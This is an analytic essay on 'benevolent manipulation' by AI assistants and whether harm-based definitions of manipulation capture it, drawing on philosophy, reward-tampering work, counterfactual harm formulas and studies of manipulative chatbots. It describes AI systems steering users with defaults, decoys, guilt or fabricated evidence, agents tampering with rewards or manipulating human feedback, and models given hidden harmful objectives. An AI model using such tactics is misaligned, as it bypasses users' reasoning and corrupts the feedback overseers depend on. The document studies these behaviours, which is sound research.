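# Benevolent manipulation by AI and the limits of harm-based definitions

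## What benevolent manipulation is, with three test cases

Benevolent manipulation is manipulation that aims to leave its target better off and succeeds. For example, someone plays on a person's bias or guilt, and the person ends up healthier or with more savings as a result. Medical ethicists have worried about it for decades, since a doctor can get a patient to take a necessary drug by making refusal awkward. Economists and lawyers took it up when they began proposing menus and forms that steer people toward better choices. AI systems raise the issue again because people now ask chat assistants what to eat and how to spend their money, and some of the rules for those systems, including the European Union's AI Act, deal with manipulation mainly through the harm it causes.

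In the meal case, the first of three, a user asks an ordering assistant for dinner. The assistant preselects a healthier dish, which the user can change with one tap. Next to it, the assistant lists a decoy, a similar but plainly worse dish included only to make the healthier one look good. Every statement on the screen is true. The user keeps the default, but would have ordered something less healthy without the default and the decoy.

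The coach case adapts an example from Klenk (2024), *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*. A user asks a health assistant for help keeping to a diet. The assistant reviews the user's recent purchases and says, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." The user feels bad, goes back to the diet, and is better off for it. In Klenk's original, the user doesn't ask for help. Adding the request makes the goal the user's own, so nobody can object that the assistant imposed it.

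In the equal-options case, an assistant uses the same default and the same kind of decoy to steer a user toward one of two dishes that are equally good for them. A commission from one of the restaurants could explain the steering, but the case doesn't depend on it. If this is manipulation, it is welfare-neutral, because it changes what the user chooses without making them better or worse off.

These techniques are ordinary. Defaults draw on status quo bias, the tendency to leave things as they are. Pilli and Nallur (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, give a chatbot's suggested restaurant as an everyday example. In their experiment, a chatbot presented 756 people with choices about budgets, investments and college jobs. When an easy task came before the choice, the results matched earlier studies of the bias in two of the three scenarios,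 so a chatbot's default seems to influence choices, but not reliably. Van den Enden and Geyskens (2021), in *Attract the best*, found that adding a less attractive food as a decoy to a choice between a healthy and an unhealthy snack helped people pick the healthy one. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, found decoy effects in 3.6 million wine purchases from British grocery stores, a setting unrelated to health.

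### Manipulation, bounded rationality and nudges

Manipulation falls between rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion offers honest reasons and evidence and leaves the person to weigh them. Coercion restricts the person's acceptable alternatives, typically with a threat. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018), Robert Noggle imagines that Irving wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of reasons to give her and is unwilling to use force. Irving can still charm her, exaggerate, nag, sulk, make her doubt her own judgment or make her feel guilty. People ordinarily call all of these manipulation, and the coach's remark would easily count too.

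Manipulation, as used here, is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that works by evading or impairing the target's reasoning, or by pressure. The definition has to cover how the influence works because dressing up for a job interview is also neither persuasion nor coercion, yet as Klenk points out, it does not look like manipulation.

Philosophers dispute nearly every part of that definition, which mentions pressure to cover cases like the coach. Many definitions require manipulation to be covert. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as covertly subverting a person's decision-making. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, describe it as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding, but add that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. A user who reads the coach's message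 knows exactly what the assistant is trying to do, yet people commonly call such guilt trips manipulative.

Manipulation is benevolent only if both the intention and the result are good. If the coach's shaming sends the user into a week of misery and overeating, the manipulation was well-intentioned but not benevolent. A good aim doesn't justify the method, either. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) argues that systems promoting healthier behaviour or better learning can have a desirable goal and still bypass reasoning or consent.

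The default and the decoy work because people decide with limited time, attention and computing power, a condition usually called bounded rationality. They rely on shortcuts, which produce predictable biases. Keeping whatever is already selected is one such shortcut, and often a sensible one. Pilli and Nallur insist that the shortcuts are neither good nor bad in themselves, and that a chatbot could use a bias to guide someone toward a good decision, or choose its wording to weaken the bias. Biases are useful to a manipulator because they are predictable. A designer who knows that people tend to keep the preselected dish can pick the dish for them, and the user's own view of the food need play little part in the choice.

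A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define it, is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters people's choices without removing any option or changing incentives much. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, gives the standard examples: a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level, and an employer that enrols staff in a pension plan and lets them opt out. The meal case clearly fits this definition. The coach's remark probably does not, because it makes the user feel bad about having chosen one of the options without changing how they are presented.

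Whether a nudge is also manipulation depends on the nudge, since Sunstein's examples range from reminders and GPS directions to subliminal messages urging people to eat healthy food. Dworkin thinks that calling an opt-out default manipulative stretches the word until it is useless. Noggle treats the question as open, and asks whether a surgeon manipulates a patient by quoting a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate, when the first wording makes patients more likely to agree to the operation. If Dworkin is right, the default in the meal case may be innocent on its own. The decoy looks worse, because nobody expects the user to order it and it is on the list only to distort a comparison.

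Defenders of nudging usually reply that some arrangement is unavoidable. Something has to sit at eye level in the cafeteria, so they see no reason to object when the manager chooses it deliberately. Noggle answers with a story about a crowded subway car. Jones is bound to bump into other passengers, and he takes advantage of this to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping is inevitable does not excuse that bump. This seems right, but it shows only that inevitability is no defence, not that the cafeteria manager has done anything like what Jones did. The defenders' reply does not apply to the decoy anyway, because an ordering assistant can leave it out.

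### Paternalism is something else

Thaler and Sunstein called their programme "libertarian paternalism", which may be one reason people confuse paternalism with manipulation. Paternalism is interfering with people's choices, or substituting one's judgment for theirs, for their own good. On Dworkin's analysis, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only because whoever does it believes it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their good. None of these conditions requires trickery or pressure. A law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets, for example, is openly paternalistic.

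The philosopher George Tsai argues that even rational persuasion can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust in the other person's capacity to recognise or weigh the reasons that bear on their own good. Giving reasons can then be insulting and intrusive. Suppose an ordering assistant answered every request for a burger with four paragraphs of accurate evidence on saturated fat, because its designers doubted that users could think about food unaided. The paragraphs wouldn't bypass anyone's reasoning, but the user might still reasonably feel talked down to. Bondy (2024) replies that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is so in the special sense of interfering with a person's inquiry to improve that person's beliefs.

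Manipulation can be entirely selfish, and so not paternalistic, as when a teenager nags a parent for a new phone. The equal-options case is not paternalistic either, because the user gains nothing from being steered and no one thinks they do. The motive for the steering may be a commission.

Paternalism and manipulation can overlap in the meal case, but only on some definitions of paternalism. Every dish is still available, so the user's liberty seems intact, and on a strict reading Dworkin's interference condition is not met. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader condition that requires only interference with a person's decision-making, and a decoy plausibly meets it. The coach case raises a problem of consent, because the user asked for help with a diet and it is not obvious that this included agreeing to be shamed. Paternalism depends largely on why someone interferes and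 manipulation on how they do it, so a good motive alone cannot settle whether the method was manipulative.

### Identification and evaluation

Noggle separates two questions that a theory of manipulation has to answer. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. Klenk also separates them, with designers in mind, because someone who wants to build a health assistant that does not manipulate first needs reliable criteria for telling whether a message is manipulative.

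*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) applies the separation in an experiment. Its taxonomy first asks whether an influence is manipulation, based on criteria such as hidden intent and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, and then whether it is right or wrong. In the experiment, 1,035 people discussed everyday problems with a chatbot. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden aim that was harmful to the user, and in others it had a hidden prosocial aim. The researchers classed both as manipulative. The classification is not entirely clear-cut, because their own example of the prosocial version is supportive advice that preserves the user's autonomy, which hardly sounds like manipulation. Still, a taxonomy in this order can accommodate the meal case.

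People tend to mix the questions up. Dworkin cites 2015 experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum in which people's views on whether a nudge was manipulative varied with whether it favored their own politics. Respondents on the left generally supported a nudge when the example used to illustrate it had a liberal agenda and opposed it when the example had a conservative one, and respondents on the right did the reverse.

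The two answers constrain each other. If manipulation is every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and is always wrong whatever the consequences, then rational persuasion is the only legitimate influence left. Few people would accept that, as Noggle says, so one of the answers has to be revised. A quicker solution is to define manipulation as wrongful influence, much as murder is wrongful homicide, but most philosophers avoid this. Allen Wood, quoted by Noggle, objects that a word like "manipulation" is more useful in moral argument if it refers to objective facts, which can then serve as reasons for condemning or approving what someone did.

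A harm condition, under which influence counts as manipulation only if it harms the target or is likely to, is a milder version of the same shortcut. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives Article 5 of the EU AI Act as an example. The article covers subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm, though strictly it is a ban and not a definition of manipulation. Harm is the most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong when it is wrong, so it helps answer the evaluation question, but a harm condition uses it to answer the identification question.

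A regulator can check whether someone lost money or fell ill more easily than it can check the state of a user's reasoning, so requiring harm is not a mistake in itself. But this requirement excludes the meal case and the equal-options case before anyone has examined the decoy.

A definition can include a value judgment without mentioning harm. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to their users, defines manipulation as exploiting people's thinking or feelings in ways that primarily serve the system's or designer's objectives rather than the user's reflective interests. Under this definition, the equal-options case would be manipulation if there were a commission, and the meal case would not be, provided the user would want to eat more healthily on reflection. The same passage adds that manipulation is not inherently unethical and that influence may be acceptable when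 it serves the user's own goals. This seems hard to reconcile with the definition, which excludes influence that mainly serves the user's goals.

Akbulut and colleagues take nearly the opposite position and use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably. They can do this because they recognise process harm, the harm said to lie in having one's reasoning subverted, whatever the outcome. On their account, manipulation always does process harm and may also do outcome harm, such as worse health or lost money. Bengio and colleagues report that many ethicists likewise regard manipulation as intrinsically harmful. If process harm is enough to satisfy a harm condition, the condition excludes no manipulation, so the objection is to definitions that require outcome harm.

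If manipulation requires a harmful outcome, then two assistants could use the same default and the same kind of decoy on the same user, and only the one steering the user toward the dish that is worse for them would be manipulating. If it doesn't require one, then definitions meant to protect people will also cover influence that leaves them healthier, and any objection to that influence will have to rest on something other than its outcome.

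## How formal definitions of AI manipulation use harm

Researchers who test AI systems for manipulation need a definition they can apply to a transcript or a training set-up. Few of their definitions explicitly require harm, but researchers often bring in the welfare of the person being influenced indirectly, through the baseline they choose for comparison or the instructions they give a model in an experiment.

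### A benefit to the system

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines manipulation for systems that act only by producing text. Under this definition, a system's communication is manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the system, for at least one of three reasons. The first is that the system bypassed the person's rational deliberation. The second is that the person adopted a faulty mental state, meaning a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of the standard for its kind, such as a false belief or undeserved guilt. The third is that the person is under pressure, because the system will make them worse off if they don't do what it says.

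The definition has no clause about harm to the person. The philosopher Anne Barnhill's definition comes close to having one, since she holds that the faulty mental state is typically not in the target's best interests. Kenton and colleagues describe her view but leave that condition out. They write that, from a security point of view, they "would rather be aware of each of these behaviours" even where the behaviour helps the person, and they accept that a definition this wide may also include some emotional stories and jokes. Their definition of deception doesn't require harm either, so a white lie that benefits the listener still counts. They also don't require intent, and they take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong.

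Here, a response "benefits" the system if it raises the reward, or lowers the loss, that training optimises. Biologists who study deception in animals have to infer benefit from evolutionary fitness, which is hard to measure, whereas the designers of an AI system usually know its objective because they chose it. Kenton and colleagues include the benefit clause to separate manipulation from error. Errors have many causes, including chance, and designers may never eliminate them all, but if training rewards manipulation, designers can change what it rewards.

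Suppose the company in the meal case trains its ordering assistant with a reward for every healthy order. The reward goes up when the user keeps the healthier dish, so the steering meets the benefit clause. If the decoy also bypasses the user's deliberation, the steering is manipulation under Kenton and colleagues' definition, even though the user eats better. A system whose reward exactly matched the user's welfare would meet the clause every time it steered the user to a better outcome.

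Now suppose the company rewards the assistant only for taking orders down accurately, and the assistant uses decoys because the menus in its training data were full of them. The user sees the same screen and picks the same dish for the same reason. But the reward doesn't depend on which dish the user orders, so the system gains nothing and the definition classes the decoy as an error. It would do so even if the decoy favoured the less healthy dish. The clause helps designers work out whether their reward encourages the behaviour, but it has little to do with whether the steering helped or hurt anyone.

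### Four axes

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that looking only at a system's objective misses manipulation that a model has learned by imitating internet data, where the problem lies in the training data. They describe the space of possible definitions, without settling on one of their own, using four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

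A system has an incentive for some behaviour if the behaviour would raise its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows a system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the quantity the system maximises. If a path runs from the decisions to that quantity through the user's preferences, the system has an incentive to control those preferences. For example, a video recommender that maximises engagement might get people to start a long series, since they will later feel they have invested too much time to stop. An incentive doesn't guarantee that the system will act on it, so Carroll and colleagues add intent. They say a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as planning how the behaviour serves its objective.

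Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They classify influence that people know about as persuasion if those people agree to it and as coercion if they don't. In the coach case, the user can see what the coach's remark is for. If the user resents the remark but gives in to it, this rule makes it coercion. But elsewhere in the paper they take coercion to mean reducing someone's acceptable choices to one, and the user can still order anything.

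In their discussion of harm, Carroll and colleagues observe that some apparent manipulation seems beneficial, such as making organ donation the default, though one could call even this harmful because it overrides deliberation. They then describe Kenton and colleagues as defining manipulation "based on specific notions of harm", and list the definition's three causes: bypassed deliberation, faulty mental states and repercussions for not complying. That description is accurate only if these count as process harm. It is misleading if "harm" has its ordinary meaning, since a case can meet every clause of the definition and leave the person healthier and richer. Carroll and colleagues also cite the definition under incentives, because of its benefit clause, and under covertness, because bypassing deliberation includes covert messages.

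They also consider a strict definition that combines three of the axes, under which manipulation is covert, harmful behaviour that the system had an incentive to perform. They worry that this may still be too lax, because a system trying actions at random could meet all three conditions by accident. But the definition is too strict to cover benevolent manipulation. In the meal case, an assistant that earns reward for healthy orders and doesn't explain its decoy meets the incentive and covertness conditions, and is excluded only because its behaviour isn't harmful.

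### When the reward rises and the user's utility does not

A system can also gain while the user neither gains nor loses. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the observed reward, which the system receives, from the intended reward, which would track the task its designers had in mind. A system tampers with its reward when it interferes with the process that connects the two.

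Their toy example is a grid in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks toward a goal area. The designers intend to give a point for each diamond delivered and deduct one for each rock, but the agent can step on tiles that change these values. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both values to +1 and delivers everything. With one diamond and two rocks, its observed reward would be 3 and the intended reward −1.

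Many systems learn their reward from human feedback, so a system can raise its reward by manipulating whoever gives the feedback. This is called feedback tampering. Carroll and colleagues quote a description in which the agent manipulates the user to give feedback that "boosts agent reward but not user utility". This wording refers to the user's welfare, but it is weaker than a harm condition because it requires only that the user's utility not rise. Suppose a health assistant flatters a user into giving five stars to a meal plan that is no better or worse than the user's usual one. The feedback-tampering wording covers this case, but a harm condition would not, because the user has lost nothing. Neither covers manipulation that leaves the user better off.

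### Counterfactual harm and the choice of baseline

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, gave harm a formula. They start from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. Their version compares the action with a chosen default action. For a finite list of possible outcomes, the harm done by an action is

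$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here *a* is the agent's action, *x* the circumstances and *y* the outcome. The default action is *ā*, and *y\** is an outcome it might have produced instead. *U* is the person's utility. For each outcome the default might have produced, the formula takes the amount by which the person would have been better off, or zero if they would have been worse off, and weights it by the probability of that outcome. Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit.

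Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both give an 80% survival rate, so they look identical in outcome statistics. But half of the patients the second treatment kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is zero. They also prove that the expected benefit of an action minus its expected harm equals the change in expected utility. A policy can therefore raise average welfare and still harm some of the people it affects.

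Whether an action counts as harmful depends heavily on the default it is compared with. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a drug with a placebo, and a doctor accused of negligence with standard clinical practice. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies software that helps an expert classify something, and compares the expert's answer with the one the expert would have given alone. This baseline suits steering well. Under it, the software can do counterfactual harm only where the expert would have been right without it. By the same reasoning, an ordering assistant can't harm a user who was about to make the worst available choice.

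*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) adds a default utility to the model, a fixed level between the worst and best outcomes, so that a result can count as bad relative to a standard as well as to an alternative. If the default utility were the value of an ordinary burger, someone steered from a salad to a burger would still meet the standard. Under the counterfactual formula, with a plain menu as the default, the same steering is a harm.

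Baselines are harder to choose when a system changes what people want. Using a person's initial state as the baseline treats every change as suspect, though people change constantly without being manipulated. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compare a recommender with "natural preference shifts", ideally the changes in someone who could see all the available content and freely decide what to look at. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so they substitute the preferences a user would develop with a recommender that picks items at random. They then ask how much a user with those preferences would have valued the items that the real recommender led people to choose.

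In a test on simulated users, a recommender that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement scored 7.49 by the preferences users ended up with, but −1.09 by their natural preferences. When the researchers penalised departures from users' natural and initial preferences, the scores were 5.28 and 4.57. The penalty reduced engagement somewhat but kept users' preferences much closer to what they would naturally have been.

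This measures distance from a baseline, not harm. The paper acknowledges that its method will penalise some safe policies, and a recommender that got people interested in cooking vegetables could be one of them. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues were more doubtful that the baseline is neutral. Natural shifts might leave people more polarised, and "no recommender" could mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's product or no platform at all.

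Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid judging changes to a person's beliefs or preferences. They call part of a system's environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and if deliberate action on it can easily turn out badly. A person's political beliefs are one example. Their training method rewards the system only for effects that don't depend on changing the delicate part. It scores each action as if the person's beliefs or preferences were what they would have been under a default action. The system then has no incentive to change them, though it may still do so as a side effect.

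In this account, designers consider harm only when deciding which parts of a person are delicate. The system then loses its incentive to influence those parts, whether for good or bad ends. This is safe only if the delicate parts are also stable, so that unintended influence is unlikely to do damage. Farquhar and colleagues compare something both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives any amount of fumbling.

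Later work suggests that no objective fully solves the problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose preferences an AI system can change, so the same event can be good by their old preferences and bad by their new ones. It compares eight natural ways of defining alignment for such people and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

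### Hidden objectives and other recent definitions

Several definitions from 2025 and 2026 are based on concealment instead of harm. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) counts an AI system as manipulating when it secretly influences what people believe, feel or decide to pursue an objective they don't know about. That objective could be the user's own good. Under this definition, an assistant is manipulating in the meal case if it doesn't say it is promoting healthier food, and in the equal-options case if it hides a commission.

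Disclosure changes the classification even if the technique still works. If the assistant told users that it favours healthier dishes, its objective would no longer be hidden, although the decoy might still distort the comparison. The coach isn't manipulating under this definition either, since the user asked for help with a diet and knows what the remark is for. This result is a little awkward, because Smith and colleagues list guilt among the emotional tactics that AI systems use to manipulate people.

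That work builds on a looser taxonomy by Shen and colleagues. Influence can count as manipulation without having every feature on the taxonomy's list, so the coach's use of guilt might qualify even if nothing is kept secret. Whether the user benefits matters only in judging whether the manipulation is wrong, as do the user's vulnerability and ability to reverse the decision.

Other recent definitions also have no harm clause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats "harmful manipulation" as a narrower category than manipulation, which allows for harmless manipulation. Klenk defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective but isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for conversations with language models, identifies manipulation by checking for 15 strategies. One is fabrication, in which a model gives the user specific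 false data or references even though its private reasoning shows that it lacks solid evidence. An assistant that invented a study to sell someone a salad would be counted as manipulative under this check, even if the salad was good for them.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) describes manipulation as digital influence designed to bypass a person's reasoning and to create an "asymmetry of outcomes" between whoever uses the AI and the person it targets. In the equal-options case, if a restaurant pays a commission for steering a diner between two equally good dishes, the restaurant gains and the diner doesn't, so the steering would count as manipulation. The meal case is harder to classify. If the company earns nothing and the user becomes healthier, the outcomes are unequal in the user's favour, and the definition doesn't specify which party has to benefit more.

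An experiment can study only harmful manipulation even when its definition of manipulation doesn't require harm. Smith and colleagues gave their model a harmful hidden objective and had 488 people ask it for advice. Participants who saw live warnings about its tactics and aims shifted their beliefs toward its objective 78% less than those who didn't. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025) instructed agents to lead simulated users to worse decisions, and the agents resorted to flattering them, reassuring them and making them anxious. Both are sensible ways to study a danger, but neither shows how often these tactics appear, or how well warnings work, when a system steers people toward something good for them.

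Akbulut and colleagues measure process harm and outcome harm separately, using a proxy for each. For process harm, they measure how often a model uses manipulative cues. For outcome harm, they measure how far people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with people who only read information cards, because they couldn't ethically cause real harm. A change for the better would therefore count as much as a change for the worse. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much influence the model had, so a test for manipulative techniques and a test for effects could flag different models.

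### One lever, three results

A small calculation shows how a harm condition applies to a single technique. It uses a common model of bounded rationality, in which people choose by true value plus an error. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) has a model of this kind, in which noise can lead someone to pick the option they value less. In this calculation, the error is a fixed bias, and the assistant's default and decoy together add 4 to the apparent value of whichever dish they favour. The user orders the dish with the higher apparent value, and the user's welfare is the true value of that dish.

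The salad is truly worth 8 to the user and the burger 5. A bias adds 5 to the burger, perhaps because the user is hungry and the photograph is good, so the user orders the burger, which scores 10 against the salad's 8. If the lever is applied to the salad, it adds 4, so the user orders the salad, 12 to 10, and welfare rises from 5 to 8. If the user has no bias and the same lever is applied to the burger, the user orders the burger instead of the salad, 9 to 8, and welfare falls from 8 to 5. If both dishes are worth 8, the lever can switch the user's choice from one to the other, and welfare stays at 8.

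| Where the lever is | Apparent values without it | Apparent values with it | Change in welfare | Does a harm condition flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the salad, for a user biased toward the burger | Burger 10, salad 8 | Salad 12, burger 10 | +3 | No |
| On the burger, for an unbiased user | Salad 8, burger 5 | Burger 9, salad 8 | −3 | Yes |
| On one of two equally good dishes | 8 each | 12 and 8 | 0 | No |

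Richens and colleagues' formula gives a harm of 3 for the unbiased user and zero for the others when the default action is to show a plain menu. Under a different default, the formula can count an assistant that does nothing as harmful. If every other ordering app already used the lever on the salad, and that practice became the default, an assistant showing a plain menu would harm the biased user by 3.

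Definitions without a harm clause classify these cases by other criteria. Kenton and colleagues' definition depends on whether the order affects the system's reward, and Smith and colleagues' on whether the user knows the system's aim. A rule modelled on feedback tampering would cover cases where the system gains and the user doesn't. These would include both the unbiased user and the equally good dishes, provided the system gained from the order. If designers treated the apparent values as delicate, an assistant that aims at the user's welfare would get no credit for the 3 points it could gain with the salad. The calculation would use the original apparent values of 10 and 8, which favour the burger, so the assistant would have no reason to use the lever.

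Assistants serve many people and will misjudge some of them. Suppose nine users in ten are like the biased one, but the tenth has no bias, and for that user the burger really is worth 8 and the salad 5. The lever makes the salad appear to be worth 9, so the tenth user switches to it and loses 3. The expected benefit per user is 2.7 and the expected harm is 0.3, for a net gain of 2.4. The tenth user's case meets a harm condition applied to each person individually, but no case meets a condition that requires the lever to be likely to harm a given user, because the chance of harm is only one in ten.

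A harm condition can also miss an assistant that pushes the worse dish. If the assistant applies the lever to the burger for the user who is already biased toward it, the burger wins by 14 to 8 instead of 10 to 8. The user would have ordered the burger anyway, so the counterfactual harm is zero.

The change in welfare doesn't distinguish the lever from honest help either. An assistant could give the biased user accurate information that cut the bias from 5 to 2. The user would then rate the burger 7 and the salad 8, order the salad, and gain the same 3 points of welfare. But the information would make the user's view of the burger more accurate, while the lever wouldn't correct that view at all and would make the salad look better than it is.

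## What counts as harm or benefit to the user

In an example, we can assume that a salad is worth 8 to a user and a burger 5, but an assistant's designers would have to find out what each is worth. They could ask whether the user enjoyed the meal, whether it served a goal the user had stated, whether the user approved of the choice afterwards, or whether the user would have made it with a clear head. These standards often agree, but when they don't, steering the user toward a meal can be harmless by one standard and harmful by another. More facts about the meal won't settle which standard to use.

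A 1998 experiment suggests a case where they differ. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes how Read and van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, to be delivered a week later. Some workers chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier. Among workers whose snacks would arrive at the same time of day, those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy.

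Suppose a user orders a snack through an AI assistant at four o'clock, for delivery at four o'clock the following week. The user is hungry and, left alone, would choose a Mars bar. The assistant preselects an apple and lists a smaller, more expensive apple as a decoy, and the user keeps the default. When the apple arrives, the user is hungry again and would rather have chocolate, so judged by immediate satisfaction, the assistant has done a small harm. If the user had once told the assistant that they wanted to lose weight, then judged by their stated goals, it has done them some good. If they had never mentioned a goal, this second standard can't settle whether the assistant helped or harmed them. If they had also said they wanted to enjoy their afternoons more, the apple helps with one goal and hinders the other.

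If later approval is the test of benefit, the result depends on when the user is asked. A user steered from chocolate to apples is annoyed at first but may be pleased by bedtime. After a year, they may be grateful, or they may feel they gave up chocolate for no visible result. It's hard to say which of these moments should count. Asking what the user would prefer if they made no errors seems to avoid this problem, since that preference shouldn't vary with mood or time of day, and defenders of nudging rely on it heavily.

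### Preferences without error

Conventional economics assumes that people have stable preferences, and counts them as better off when they get more of what they prefer. But experiments have repeatedly shown that people's choices shift with details that seem irrelevant to their interests. One popular response, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification, is to treat the inconsistent choices as mistakes. The economist works out what the person would have chosen if nothing had distorted their reasoning, and uses those reconstructed preferences to measure welfare.

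Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

Infante and colleagues object that reconstructing people's error-free preferences treats each person as a rational agent with settled goals, trapped inside a psychological shell that stops the agent from achieving them. The economists who rely on this inner agent assume it is rational but never describe its psychology. If there is no such agent, there may be no error-free preferences to reconstruct.

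Their first example comes from a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. The experimenters gave some students a coffee mug and asked whether they would sell it back at various prices. They asked other students to choose between a mug and the same sums of money. Students in both groups would go home with a mug or cash, yet the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. Being told that the mug is already yours is hardly a good reason to value it at more than double, so the difference seems irrational. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

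The snack order has the same problem, because either choice could be called the mistake. Hunger may distort the choice a user makes while hungry. But the snack will arrive when the user is hungry, and someone who has just eaten lunch may be bad at imagining that. If neither choice is the true one, an assistant that gets the user to take the apple has swayed the decision without correcting or causing an error.

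Infante and colleagues acknowledge that the objection has limits. In some energy markets, competing suppliers sell exactly the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to find the cheapest. It's reasonable to call this a mistake, because people presumably want to pay less for the same thing. An assistant that used a default to put them on the cheapest tariff would benefit them by almost any standard. Tariffs can be ranked by price, independently of anyone's judgment, but there is no similar ranking of apples and Mars bars. Ranking them by health doesn't settle how much this user should care about health compared with pleasure.

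Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria example makes their own position harder to defend. They argue that the director can't just give diners what they would have chosen on their own, because if the arrangement of the counter changes what people pick, their true preferences "do not formally exist". This is a good argument against the idea of a neutral counter, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise to make the same diners better off by their own judgment.

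*The econ within or the econ above* offers a reply that doesn't need an inner agent. It separates procedural rationality, which is roughly reasoning correctly, from structural rationality, which is roughly having attitudes that fit together. On a structural account, purified preferences can be the ones a person would have if their attitudes were coherent. For example, if a user wants to lose weight, thinks snacks make a difference and regrets most of the chocolate they eat, most of their attitudes favour an apple over chocolate.

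Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, also questions the critique. He reads it as making three complaints: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should make choosing easier instead of trying to satisfy them. In a short reply, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they had attacked.

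The structural reply seems right that purification doesn't require an inner agent, but it helps less when a person's attitudes don't favour either option. Coherence rules out valuing the mug at both prices but doesn't determine which one to keep, and someone who loves chocolate and also wants to be slim could become coherent in either direction. The assistant's designers would then have to choose the direction, and the user would no longer be the judge. A formula for counterfactual harm doesn't avoid the problem, since it takes the person's utility as an input.

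### Approval as a test of harm

Approval is much easier to observe than error-free preferences. Chat assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and AI companies use people's ratings and comparisons to train their models. A high rating looks like decent evidence that a conversation did the user no harm.

A study from January 2026 gives reason to doubt this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude is made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. The researchers used a tool that classifies and summarises conversations, so that nobody has to read an individual user's chats.

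Under one definition, people are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Someone can be disempowered in this sense without being worse off in health or money. An AI that replaces the user's value judgments with its own risks disempowering them, "however well-intentioned" it is.

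Transcripts seldom show what someone really values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is the potential for a conversation to lead to one of these distortions. One model screened out conversations where disempowerment was unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from none to severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

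According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe potential appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% for software development.

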